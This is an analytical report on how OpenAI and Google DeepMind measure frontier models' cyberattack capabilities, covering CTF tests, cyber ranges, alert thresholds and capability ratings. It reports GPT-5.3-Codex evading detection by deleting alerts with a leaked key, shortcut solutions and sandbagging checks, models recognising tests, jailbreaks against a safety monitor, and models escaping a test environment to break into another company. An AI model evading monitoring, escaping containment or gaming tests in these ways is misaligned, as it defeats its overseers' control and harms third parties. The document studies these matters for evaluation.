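A range tests whether a model can decide what to do next, whereas the instructions in a CTF challenge might tell it to take apart a particular program and find its flaw. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), for a coding model released that February, describes one range scenario. GPT-5.3-Codex had to realise that an internal server was running a modified program, find a copy of it elsewhere on the network, analyse it and use what it had learned to take over the server. Earlier models managed the last step only after the testers gave them the necessary memory addresses, but GPT-5.3-Codex did it without that help.

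Ranges can also include some defences. In another scenario, the model had to learn the network's detection rules and avoid triggering them, and triggering too many at once locked it out temporarily. GPT-5.3-Codex at first triggered so many alerts that it could not finish. It then found a key that the designers had left in a log by mistake, used it to enter the system that collected the alerts, deleted them and captured the flag. After OpenAI removed the key, the model kept trying similar approaches and failed.

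OpenAI counted this scenario as a failure, which is reasonable if the question is whether the model can evade detection as the designers intended. But hospitals also leave keys in logs, so the episode is at least as informative about the model's resourcefulness as the official result is about its stealth. Reporting only a "fail" would leave out that evidence of resourcefulness.

OpenAI acknowledges that its ranges still do not represent a hardened target, one with defences and monitoring that could disrupt an attack in progress. The ranges also have less clutter than a real network, which contains forgotten accounts, abandoned projects and machines that nobody can explain, so the best path is easier to find. The independent ranges used to test Mythos Preview in 2026 also lacked many defensive tools. The Frontier Model Forum makes the same criticism of ranges in general.

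Success on a cyber range is better evidence than a high CTF score that a model can carry out an entire attack, but only against networks similar to the range.

### When a test saturates

A test saturates when models score so highly that it can no longer detect improvement. Cybench reached this point for Anthropic with Mythos Preview. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), which describes a hacking agent called CAI, argues that the agent's victories prove "Jeopardy" contests, made up of separate puzzles, obsolete as evaluation tools. The paper also concedes that these victories do not guarantee success in the real world, and blames researchers for optimising their agents to win such contests.

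A test that the best models have mastered can still be informative about a weak model that fails it, so "obsolete" is too strong. But for the leading models, a saturated test does little to support a rating in either direction. They have passed it, so it can't rule out the capability, and if the tested skill was never sufficient for that capability, even a perfect score can't establish it.

OpenAI was in this position with GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach all three marks, which it now called "canary thresholds". OpenAI said that it had no definitive evidence of High capability but could no longer rule it out, and gave the model a precautionary rating. Reaching the marks removed OpenAI's grounds for ruling out High capability, but the tests were no better at establishing it than they had been in November.

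| OpenAI's results, February 2026 | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Professional CTF | Same as the newer model | Same as the older model |
| CVE-Bench | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber range scenarios passed | 53% | 80% |

The two models scored almost the same on the CTF and CVE-Bench tests, although the cyber range results suggest that the newer one was considerably better at long operations. In Irregular's tests, however, GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 86% on network attacks, 72% on vulnerability research and 53% on evasion, while GPT-5.2-thinking, a general model that OpenAI had not treated as High, scored 100%, 80% and 53%. The comparison is rough because Irregular ran these two models in different software, but it gives no sign that the newer model was much more capable.

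Irregular also tested GPT-5.3-Codex on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks that require a model to plan, respect constraints and recover from unexpected events. The model solved none of them. That failure would rule out a High rating only if every High model could solve these attacks, which nobody has shown. A developer that wanted to avoid the rating could still have made a reasonable case from the result, because the attacks look closer to real operations than CTF challenges do. But OpenAI was right not to rely on a single hard test after its own three tests no longer ruled out the capability.

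The natural response to saturation is to write harder tests, and OpenAI did this throughout 2025. It replaced trivial CTF challenges in July, expanded the range from two scenarios to five in August and added four more in November. This keeps the tests useful but makes scores from different dates hard to compare. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fully passed six of the eight scenarios (75%) in the November results, but passed nine of fifteen (60%) in the larger February set. A reader who saw only the percentages might think the model had become worse.

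Models also improve faster than developers can build harder tests. When no suitable test is ready, the developer has to rely more on expert judgement, commission slower investigations, or assume that the model has the capability. The last option is the most cautious, but it makes the rating less informative, because a model that barely reaches the marks and one that far exceeds the threshold can both be rated "High".

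### The case for CTF scores as early indicators

Researchers who defend CTF scores mostly accept these limits but argue that the scores are still useful. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) notes that the challenges lack stealth, persistence, movement across a network and interaction with defenders, but calls them useful because they are controlled, reproducible and safe. A developer can run the same 50 challenges on every new model under the same conditions, so a comparison between two models may be sound even if the scores are weak evidence of how either would perform against a real hospital's network.

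*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) goes further and calls CTF and practical exploitation tests "invaluable" for judging two parts of a threshold: whether a model can create novel or expert-level attacks, and whether it changes the techniques that attackers use. The claim is persuasive for the first part. The difficult part of many attacks is technical, and Google's researchers found that building the malicious software or exploit was on average the most expensive phase. If a model can do this expert work, criminals may be able to supply the patience, stolen passwords and stealth themselves, so a test that omits those things could still measure the skill they lack.

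The events of 2025 and 2026 give this view some support, because anyone who dismissed CTF scores as puzzle-solving would have been poorly prepared for what followed. The scores rose steeply between August and November 2025. In February 2026 OpenAI could no longer rule out High, and in April Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview was finding zero-days in major operating systems and browsers.

But this is a single sequence of events, and models were improving at many other things at the same time, so a rising score on a programming test might have given the same warning. The CTF score also stopped giving early warning when it was most needed. It did not change between GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex, while the range score rose by 27 percentage points and OpenAI changed its rating.

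CTF scores are most useful while they are low or rising. A low score from a well-conducted test is fairly good evidence that a model cannot do difficult technical work alone, and a rapid rise is a reason to start more realistic tests and prepare safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to base threshold decisions on several kinds of evidence. An early warning requires less evidence, but it must be set far enough below the threshold that the slower tests can finish before a model reaches the threshold.

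## Google's early-warning alerts for Gemini models

Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds to give itself time to prepare before a model reaches a critical capability level (CCL). When Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks in June 2025, Google thought a model might reach the CCL within months. By February 2026, three more models had passed the alert threshold, and Google had judged each to be below the CCL. But in the meantime it had rewritten the CCL and replaced most of its tests.

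### How the alert threshold works

Google writes in its *Gemini 2.5* technical report that it sets alert thresholds "significantly below" its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). It calls this gap a safety buffer. Google chooses the thresholds so that, if a model stays below one, its models are unlikely to reach the CCL before the next regular round of tests. It also runs extra tests when it expects or sees exceptional progress.

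The buffer works only if models improve fairly steadily, a premise Google calls the "approximate continuity assumption". If a model could go from mediocre to expert between two rounds of tests, a threshold set anywhere above mediocre would give no warning.

Suppose a model would reach the CCL at a test score of *C*, scores rise by at most *g* points a month, and Google tests every *m* months. The alert threshold can then be no higher than

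*C* − *g* × *m*

The table shows the result for invented numbers, with the CCL at a score of 80.

| Months between tests | Fastest progress per month | Highest safe alert threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 points | 50 |
| 1 | 10 points | 70 |
| 3 | 20 points | 20 |

An alert means that a model could reach the Critical Capability Level (CCL) before Google next tests, so it depends on how often Google tests as well as on how capable the model is. For example, if scores rise by at most 10 points a month, a model that scores 60 sets off the alert when Google tests every three months but not when it tests every month.

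An alert does not mean that a model will reach the CCL before the next round of tests. With tests every three months, a model that scores 51 sets off the alert, but if progress then slows to 3 points a month, its successors will need almost ten months to reach the CCL at 80. Even a working alert threshold will therefore produce some false alarms.

The continuity assumption is reasonable, but it can fail when developers change how a model runs as well as what it has learned, because its scores can then rise suddenly. The scores of OpenAI's models on professional hacking challenges rose by 49 percentage points in three months of 2025, partly because the newer model could work for longer, and a buffer designed for 10 points a month would have been too small for that rise.

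### The alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on two suites of CTF challenges. The newer one, the "key skills" benchmark, had 48 challenges from an outside supplier and followed the attack research by Rodriguez and colleagues. It covered four areas:

- **Reconnaissance:** finding information and applying it to an attack, such as working out which software a hospital's website runs.
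- **Tool development:** designing and writing software made for hacking, such as an exploit.
- **Tool usage:** using common programs and security tools for routine steps, such as scanning a network.
- **Operational security:** staying hidden during and after the operation.

Google graded the challenges by whether they required the expertise of a college student (easy), a graduate student (medium) or an experienced cybersecurity professional (hard). Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 7 of the 8 easy challenges, 14 of the 28 medium ones and 6 of the 12 hard ones. Google called the result on the hard challenges surprisingly good. A challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded once in dozens of attempts, so the figures show what the model could do at its best.

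In the older "autonomous offense" suite, the model had to break into simulated servers. It solved 74 of 76 easy challenges, 11 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. Google now considered the easy and medium challenges too easy and the hard ones still too difficult, so the suite showed little about how far the model had advanced.

Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached either of the two cyber CCLs then in force. The alert concerned only the uplift level, which a model would reach by making high-impact attacks at least ten times cheaper. Google ruled out that level because the model still struggled with many of the hard challenges, which Google considered the most representative of real attacks. But Google thought it "possible that subsequent revisions in the next few months" would lead to a model that reached the CCL, so it promised to run cyber tests more often and speed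 up work on mitigations. It had already run some additional tests by then, in which no model reached the CCL.

Google cautiously called the outcome possible, without giving a probability, and judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro itself was unlikely to pose a significant risk of severe harm. The timescale was the useful part for the hospital official. If she had been planning to replace some unsupported software within two years, "the next few months" was a reason to do it sooner.

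Google describes its alert thresholds as internal, and the report doesn't give the score that set off the alert, so readers can't tell how narrowly the model passed the threshold.

### Three more models below the level

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (1 August 2025) covers a version of Gemini that explores several lines of reasoning at once. Google ran its full set of tests because the model differed so much from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The alert remained in effect, and Google again judged that the model had not reached either cyber CCL. Outside testers' interim results showed cyber capabilities similar to those of earlier models.

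| Challenges solved | Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older suite, easy | 74 of 76 | 73 of 76 | Suite retired |
| Older suite, medium | 11 of 13 | 13 of 13 | Suite retired |
| Older suite, hard | 1 of 13 | 3 of 13 | Suite retired |
| Key skills, hard | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| New end-to-end set | Not yet in use | Not yet in use | 0 of 13 |

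After June, Google made a few of the challenges more realistic and therefore harder, which helps explain the fall from 6 hard challenges to 4. The change also lowered the scores of older models, and Deep Think did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the revised set.

In its November report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind nevertheless compared the new model's score of 11 with a score of 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. It may have reused the June figure, or the older models may have gained from extra attempts, since Google now gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 attempts at each challenge. Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts, but it could take more steps in each, search the web and use a tool for reading long files. Google acknowledged that the results were not strictly comparable and said it cared more about measuring its newest models accurately.

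Gemini 3 Pro solved two of the 11 challenges using shortcuts the designers had not intended. Google's experts read the records of those attempts, concluded that the shortcuts had made the challenges only slightly easier, and counted both as solved.

Google had expected the key skills benchmark to become too easy for Gemini 3 Pro. Each challenge in that benchmark tests a single difficult task, such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability. Google therefore worked with the same supplier to build 13 challenges that simulate whole attacks. In one challenge, a model might have to study the target, exploit a flaw, map the network behind it and then exploit another flaw. The set covers all seven typical kinds of attack that Rodriguez and colleagues had identified. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13, and Google wrote that these preliminary results confirmed the model was below the CCL.

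Because the alert was still in effect, Google released Gemini 3 Pro with safeguards against cyber misuse, although it had judged the model to be below the CCL. The safeguards aim to stop the model from giving concrete help with an attack, but they allow it to analyse published exploits and answer general questions about offensive techniques if the answer adds little to what anyone could easily find. For example, the model could explain how malware authors disguise their code, but it should refuse to help someone attack a particular hospital.

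Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) reports the same result. Google did extra cyber testing because earlier models had passed the alert threshold. It found the new model more capable than Gemini 3 Pro but still short of the uplift that the CCL requires. The card gives no cyber scores, so readers cannot tell whether the model could now complete any of the 13 simulated attacks.

Google also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode, which uses more computing power on each problem. After accounting for the cost of that computing power, Google found that the mode did considerably worse than the ordinary model, and even heavy spending did not make it more capable. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that a rich attacker could not get better hacking from Gemini just by paying for more computing power.

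### Better measurement or a moved line

Google reported "CCL not reached" for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, but it used different definitions of the threshold. In September 2025, Google replaced the tenfold saving in the definition with "additional expected harm at severe scale". By November, it had also retired the older test suite and begun relying on the end-to-end challenges.

There is a good case that Google was simply measuring better. It had reported in June that the older suite could no longer distinguish its models, so dropping that suite lost little information. It had harder challenges ready before Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all the old ones, as a careful tester should. It also made several choices that favoured a high score for Gemini 3 Pro, including providing the extra tools and counting the shortcuts. The cyber alert also remained when its definition changed, although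 a rewritten definition can remove an alert, as happened with Google's biology alert.

There is a case that Google moved its threshold. In June, it ruled out the CCL because Gemini 2.5 Pro struggled with the hard challenges, the ones most like real attacks. Five months later, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12, so that reason no longer applied, and Google instead ruled out the CCL because the model failed a harder set. A developer could keep ruling out the CCL this way by choosing a harder test each time its model passed one. Google published neither the score on the harder set that would have counted as reaching the CCL nor a verdict on Gemini 3 Pro under the old definition.

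The end-to-end result also fits the CCL imperfectly. In June, Google had explained that failure on the older suite could not rule out the uplift level, because the model might still speed people up in phases of an attack that the suite did not cover. The new challenges partly address this by simulating whole attacks, but a model that completes three stages and fails at the fourth has not solved the challenge, even though a criminal with the right skills could complete the fourth stage himself. Solving zero out of 13 is good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro could not carry out such attacks alone, but weaker evidence about how much it would help a person, which is what the CCL is about. Google could have reduced this doubt by reporting how far the model got in each challenge.

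A score of zero is also weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability if the model was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Google ran automated checks for sandbagging in every field and found none. It also looked for subtler signs by hand in its tests of AI research and misalignment, where Gemini 3 Pro sometimes identified its environment as artificial. Google does not report a similar manual search in its cyber tests.

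On balance, the new tests were an improvement, and the November verdict is plausible, since Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the 13 challenges and so was not close to passing. But the June and November verdicts are not directly comparable because they used different definitions. Google concluded in November that Gemini 3 Pro did not meet the new definition, which leaves open whether it would have met the old one.

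### Changing the alert threshold

Google can also change the alert threshold. Under version 3.1 of its framework, published in April 2026, Google DeepMind responds to an alert by assessing how close the model is to the CCL and drawing up a response plan. Most plans will centre on safeguards, but a plan may include "updating the alert threshold" if Google judges that the model's risks remain acceptable and its capabilities "remain distant" from the CCL. The stated purpose is to keep the safety buffer appropriate.

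Google does not specify whether it would update the threshold by raising or lowering it. Here it would presumably raise the threshold, since lowering it would leave the alert in place. Elsewhere, Google says it may adjust alert thresholds or test more often if rapid progress has made the buffer inadequate. In that case it would presumably lower the thresholds.

Google could have a good reason to raise an alert threshold. In the earlier example, the CCL was at a score of 80 and the alert threshold was 50. If better evidence showed that a model would not reach the CCL until it scored 95, Google could raise the alert threshold to 65 and keep the same 30-point buffer. It would be wrong to raise it merely because models kept passing 50. An outsider could not tell which reason Google had, because Google has not published its cyber alert threshold or said how far from the CCL a model must be to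 count as "distant".

There is no sign that Google has used this option to end the cyber alert, which was still in place in February 2026. The alert became less informative as it stayed on for four models in a row. After June 2025, outsiders needed to know how much of the buffer remained, but Google reported only that some of it did.

Google's description of the buffer has also changed. In June 2025 it set the alert thresholds "significantly below" the CCLs, but in the glossary of version 3.1 it puts them "marginally earlier". More frequent testing would justify a smaller buffer, but Google gives no reason for the new wording. Its assurance has nevertheless become firmer. In the June report, Google said that models below the alert threshold were unlikely to reach a CCL before the next tests. In the February card, it wrote that it "can assume" they will not. A smaller buffer would support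 a weaker assurance unless tests had become much more frequent or progress more predictable. If the new wording is accurate, an alert today is also more urgent than the one in June 2025.

### The 2026 cyber models and the outcome of the forecast

*Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, July 2026) presented a small, inexpensive model that Google had trained to find, confirm and repair vulnerabilities. Google planned to offer it only to governments and trusted partners, to give defenders a head start. Google's security researchers had already used it on the company's own systems, where within two hours it found flaws in public-facing services that would let an attacker run code remotely, as well as a memory flaw in a sensitive service. It then wrote an exploit for the memory flaw that worked every time, despite two standard defences against such attacks.

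The researchers were testing systems their own company runs, and presumably knew more about them than an outside attacker would. Even so, the model both found the flaw and built a reliable exploit for it, which is much more than the single difficult tasks in the 2025 benchmark required.

Popa and Flynn do not state whether the model had reached the alert threshold or the CCL. The framework may not have required Google to determine this. Google must assess a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company, but says only that it may assess models that are not at the frontier. It may also skip the assessment for a small release to trusted testers if an internal body accepts the risk. Restricted access is therefore not a sign that a model has reached the CCL, and may be a reason Google has not assessed it.

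Restricting access to the specialised model also withholds only part of the capability. In a test on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber found 55 distinct confirmed problems. The ordinary Gemini 3.5 Flash found 47 with the same number of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 36.

Google introduced its flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September 2026. According to The Indian Express's *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, Google first limited access to trusted cyber defenders because of the model's advanced cyber capabilities, and planned to extend it to paying customers later. Google said it had used Argon to find a vulnerability that exposed sensitive personal information in hospital software used worldwide, and that other leading AI models had missed it. For a hospital official, this was probably the most useful Gemini result so far, because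 the hospital's suppliers could act on it.

Argon's rating is harder to interpret. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a blog review of the model's safety documents, thezvi writes that the model card's frontier safety summary "cannot rule out various thresholds". The remark does not name the thresholds, so they may not include the cyber CCL. Google uses "cannot rule out" for a model that may have reached a CCL, which is a more serious status than an alert. It gave Gemini 2.5 Deep Think this status for biology in August 2025, then decided after further analysis that the model had not reached that CCL. Thezvi also found that Argon recognises tests much more often than before, which makes any low scores less reassuring, and complained that many results came with no way to interpret them.

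In June 2025, Google said a model could reach the CCL within the next few months. By its own assessments, none did, and its latest Pro model was still below the CCL eight months later. The forecast was not wrong, because Google had said only that this could happen, and early warnings should sometimes come too early. Later events also supported the warning. Fifteen months after the alert, Google was temporarily withholding its most capable model from the general public because of its cybersecurity capabilities.

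Google's 2025 publications don't allow a stricter check of the forecast. The forecast was about a model that would make high-impact attacks ten times cheaper, and Google stopped using that definition three months later. Some Gemini model may have crossed that threshold since, but Google's later assessments used a different definition, so they don't show whether one did.

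## OpenAI's statements that models were near a level or might have reached it

In November 2025, OpenAI expected some future model to reach its High level for cyber. It wrote in December that each new model "could" reach High, and in February 2026 that it was "treating" a model as High. In neither case had OpenAI shown that a model could do what High describes, though the statements sound similar enough that a reader might have thought the second confirmed the first. By September 2026, OpenAI had found that its model GPT-6 Astra met the Critical level.

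### Four kinds of statement

| Statement | What the developer asserts | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | A coming model will, or could, reach the level | A steady rise on tests of the skills the level requires | A stated period passes and no model reaches the level |
| Failure to exclude | The evidence does not show that the model is below the level | The model passes the tests that used to rule the level out | A good test already shows that the model lacks a necessary skill |
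| Precautionary rating | The developer will apply the level's safeguards despite its doubts | Reasonable doubt, and serious harm if the model is at the level | No reasonable doubt, or safeguards that the developer did not apply |
| Finding | The model meets the definition | Demonstrations that cover every part of the definition | A part of the definition that the model cannot satisfy |

A forecast is a stronger claim when it uses "will" rather than "could" and gives a date. For example, a prediction that models will reach High within six months can turn out to be wrong, but it is almost impossible to refute a warning that they could reach it at some point.

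When a developer says it cannot rule out that a model has reached a level, the statement is directly about the evidence and only indirectly about the model. The model may be very good, or the tests may be too easy to reveal what it cannot do. A developer with poor tests could truthfully say this about almost any model. The statement is consistent with either a 5% or a 95% chance that the model is at the level.

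A precautionary rating is a decision that a developer makes before it knows whether a model has High capability. Later proof that the model never had that capability would remove the reason for the rating, but it would not show that the developer was wrong to give it. Outsiders can still check whether the developer applied the safeguards.

A finding that a model has reached a level needs the most evidence, because it has to cover the whole definition. A model that has broken into one hardened system has not yet met a definition that requires breaking into many. A single convincing demonstration by a user could overturn a developer's finding that a model has not reached a level.

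Google DeepMind has similar categories. Its alert is closest to a forecast. It has a separate status for models that it cannot rule out as being at a critical capability level, and it gave Gemini 2.5 Deep Think that status for biology. Up to February 2026, it had not used the status for cyber, because it judged all four models covered by its cyber alert to be below the level.

### The forecasts of late 2025

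OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (18 November 2025) states that the model "does not reach High capability on cybersecurity", but that the company expected "models to cross the High cybersecurity threshold in the near future". This was a firm prediction, though OpenAI gave no specific date.

OpenAI based the forecast on its own models' rising scores. Findings from Irregular, an outside tester, supported the forecast less strongly. Irregular found the model no better than GPT-5 and thought it would give a moderately skilled attacker only limited help. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group nevertheless recommended harder tests and faster investment in cyber safeguards. For the time being, the company kept the protections it had introduced with an earlier coding model and expanded its monitoring. It did not yet have a programme that reserved hacking capabilities for vetted users.

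A model below High can still help find real flaws. VentureBeat reported that users of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had uncovered a flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites, that exposed source code. A security researcher was testing how well the model could support his work when it turned up unexpected behaviour. The model was helping an expert, whereas High in OpenAI's framework requires automation.

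In its 10 December blog post, OpenAI wrote that it was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach 'High' levels" of cyber capability. This is weaker than the November forecast because it describes how OpenAI was preparing and asserts only that the level was possible. However, the post also predicted that models would continue to improve.

In the post, OpenAI promised to introduce a trusted access programme "soon", which would give people working on defence more capable versions of its models. The post did not change anyone's access to an existing model. OpenAI was already working with outside specialists who attack all its safeguards together, as a determined adversary would, and it planned to set up the Frontier Risk Council, an advisory group of experienced defenders.

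Eight days later, OpenAI published its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), which covers the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI found that this model was also below High, and repeated the November forecast word for word. The new model passed 8 of 11 cyber range scenarios, one fewer than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In Irregular's tests, each successful attempt at finding and exploiting a vulnerability cost an average of $5.90 in model fees, so an attacker could afford many failures. OpenAI had made a small change in access by starting a pilot of trusted access for defenders.

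OpenAI said GPT-5.2-Codex was not High because it performed inconsistently on CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can break into web applications. This was the only test OpenAI said the model had failed, and it did not publish the passing score. In February 2026, OpenAI reported CVE-Bench scores of 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 90% for its successor, which passed every test and was treated as High. If OpenAI changed neither the test nor the passing score in between, the passing score was above 87% and no higher than 90%. With 34 challenges and three runs of each, the two models differed by about three successful runs out of 102 on CVE-Bench, but the successor improved much more on the cyber range.

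### How people read the December post

Axios received the December post before publication and reported that upcoming models were "likely to pose a 'high' risk". "Likely" is stronger than the post's "could", but it fairly summarises the November forecast. "Risk" is a more serious problem, because OpenAI's label describes capability. An official who reads "high risk" may reasonably think that somebody has estimated the danger to organisations like hers.

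Axios also described Critical as the level at which models are unsafe to release publicly. That fits OpenAI's 2023 policy, but the version in force in December 2025 allows a release if the safeguards are good enough, a provision OpenAI relied on nine months later.

The trade press was more careful in places. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reported that some upcoming systems "may reach 'High' capability levels" and could eventually assist with complex intrusions. But it also quoted the head of the security company ThreatAware, who referred to OpenAI's warning that new models "pose 'high' cybersecurity risks", which is not quite what OpenAI had said. He used the warning to urge organisations to get basic protections right, which is still good advice.

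OpenAI is partly to blame for this confusion. In the November system card, it wrote that the model did not reach High "capability" in cyber, but that it was treating the model as High "risk" in biology and chemistry. It used the two words the same way in the December and February cards. A journalist who read these cards closely would have had good reason to think the words were interchangeable.

An accurate version of the December statement for the hospital official could read as follows:

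In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of professional-level hacking exercises. In November, a newer model scored 76%, where an exercise counted as solved if the model succeeded within 12 attempts. From these and other tests, OpenAI concluded that the newer model was still below High, the lower of its two danger levels. A model at High can write working attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. OpenAI expects later models to keep improving and is preparing as though each new one could reach High. It has not claimed that any current model has reached this level, or said when one will or how likely that is.

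OpenAI's Fouad Matin told Axios that the concern was mainly due to models' ability to work for long periods, which makes brute-force attacks possible. These attacks try one thing after another until something works. He said defenders can stop them more easily than other attacks, and "in any defended environment this would be caught pretty easily".

The remark is plausible, because an intruder who tries everything is easier to detect. It also makes the test scores weaker evidence of High capability. If the scores rose largely because models could persist for longer, and a defended network would detect that persistence, then the scores provide little evidence that models can carry out the "stealthy" intrusions in OpenAI's description. The February 2026 results fit this view, since the next model failed the range scenario that required it to avoid detection.

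However, Matin was speaking about only one kind of attack. An attacker who uses a model to write an exploit on his own computer can make thousands of noisy attempts there and only one at the hospital. It is also as hard for the official to judge whether her hospitals are "defended" as whether they are "reasonably hardened". She can take some comfort from the remark if staff watch for intruders day and night, but not if alerts go to a mailbox that nobody reads at weekends.

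### GPT-5.3-Codex: treated as High

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and called it "the first launch we are treating as High capability" in cybersecurity. The model had passed all three of OpenAI's tests, so the company could not rule out that it had reached the level. The rating was precautionary because OpenAI did "not have definitive evidence" that the model had reached it.

That day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", according to Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*. His post presented the rating as a finding, so anyone who read only the post would have taken away a claim that OpenAI declined to make in its system card. Goldman's article quoted OpenAI's caveat about the evidence, but explained the rating as OpenAI's belief that the model could meaningfully enable real-world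 harm.

OpenAI changed its safeguards considerably this time. An automated monitor checked whether a conversation concerned cybersecurity, and a second model then judged how dangerous the content was. OpenAI rerouted high-risk requests to the less capable GPT-5.2, according to its developer page *Cyber Safety*. It also launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, offered $10 million in credits for defensive work, and delayed full access through its programming interface, which would let customers automate their use of the model at scale.

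But OpenAI gave every logged-in user the advanced cyber capabilities by default, subject to monitoring, and required proof of identity only from people who frequently used the riskier functions. So the restrictions that came with "treated as High" were much milder than those Anthropic placed on Mythos Preview two months later.

The safeguards were also far from complete. Testers who spent 3,526 hours attacking the monitor found six "universal" jailbreaks, which got prohibited content past it on all six sample requests, and 132 individual cases it failed to block. The UK AI Security Institute needed about ten hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on 78% of a set of prohibited requests, given up to 200 attempts. OpenAI concluded that the remaining risk was low enough, mainly because jailbreaks were hard to find and it could detect people who used them.

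OpenAI was concerned with sustained campaigns that use custom tools and adapt to the victim's defences. It distinguished these from "conventional cyber abuse", such as phishing, basic malware and opportunistic ransomware. Many of the attacks a hospital is most likely to face are conventional in this sense, so the official learned less from the rating about everyday extortion than about a patient, well-organised intruder. However, OpenAI's safeguards also blocked requests for working malware.

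Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the protections against misalignment that the company's own framework requires for a High rating. The dispute was also a legal matter because California's AI safety law forbids misleading statements about compliance. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous and that it had intended to require these protections only for models that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods.

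OpenAI was cautious about only one half of this test. It could not rule out High cyber capability, so it assumed that the model had it. For autonomy, OpenAI wrote that it did "not yet have evidence" of the necessary ability, so it assumed that the model lacked it. Yet it acknowledged that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes, and it took the model's cyber range results as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". A consistent precautionary approach would have treated both capabilities as present, or at least explained why doubt about autonomy deserved less weight.

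### Astra: from possible to established

By July 2026, some outsiders thought that an OpenAI model had reached Critical. OpenAI had disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quoted three representatives of AI policy groups who said the incident appeared to meet the definition of Critical. One of them, the founder of the Midas Project, acknowledged that the phrase "all severity levels" in the definition left room for dispute, because the flaws used in the attack might not have been serious enough.

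A successful attack is good evidence of what a model can do against that target, but one incident does not show that it could do the same to "many" critical systems. The experts' argument was stronger under the alternative condition, which requires a novel strategy against a hardened target. OpenAI did not tell Fortune whether it thought the models had reached Critical. Two weeks later, it wrote that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High rather than Critical, but did not explain how the break-in had affected that assessment.

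OpenAI made this remark on 7 August, in the post that announced "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra. It had reached that conclusion only the night before, after a few days of tests that it described as preliminary. Again, OpenAI had not established that the model had these capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted the statement correctly but also called it a "designation", which OpenAI had not yet made. The article correctly reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development. A White House official confirmed that the company had told the administration it planned to delay the release.

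In February, "cannot rule out" had led to an immediate precautionary rating. In August, OpenAI did not announce that it was treating Astra as Critical, but applied much stricter controls. It isolated test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the encryption and protection of its weights, and paused work that did not meet the new requirements. By 18 August, OpenAI was monitoring all use of Astra with tools, and a significant number of research tasks were still on hold. It estimated that its new monitoring system used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. When monitors flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not dismiss the alarm within 30 minutes.

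The finding came on 1 September. OpenAI wrote, "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold", and described several kinds of evidence:

- **Known flaws:** Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training.
- **Recent flaws:** OpenAI therefore built its own version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed vulnerabilities in Chrome's V8 component. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two zero-days that it had discovered during the test.
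- **A hardened browser:** Astra found unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a file.
- **A hardened operating system:** Astra combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user account into one with complete control.

This is far stronger evidence than OpenAI had for GPT-5.3-Codex in February. The February tests used flaws and networks that the testers had prepared, whereas Astra found new flaws in well-protected software and built working attacks from them. However, the announcement does not establish every part of the definition. OpenAI's summary of the finding paraphrases the zero-day condition for Critical, which requires exploits in "many" critical systems, but the examples cover only one browser, one operating system and one browser component. OpenAI also called the last two assessments "expert-led" without explaining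 how much the experts did, so it is unclear whether Astra worked "without human intervention".

The finding is still believable. OpenAI may have had results that it could not publish without helping attackers, and a model that can defeat a hardened browser and a hardened operating system can probably defeat other systems too. But the second point is an inference, and a sceptic could accept every result in the announcement and still think Astra was only close to the level. Axios reported the rating more precisely than it had reported the December warning. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) describes Critical as a "capability threshold", not a level of risk.

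### How OpenAI justified releasing a Critical model

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after the finding. The release looks at first like a breach of OpenAI's framework, which requires the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

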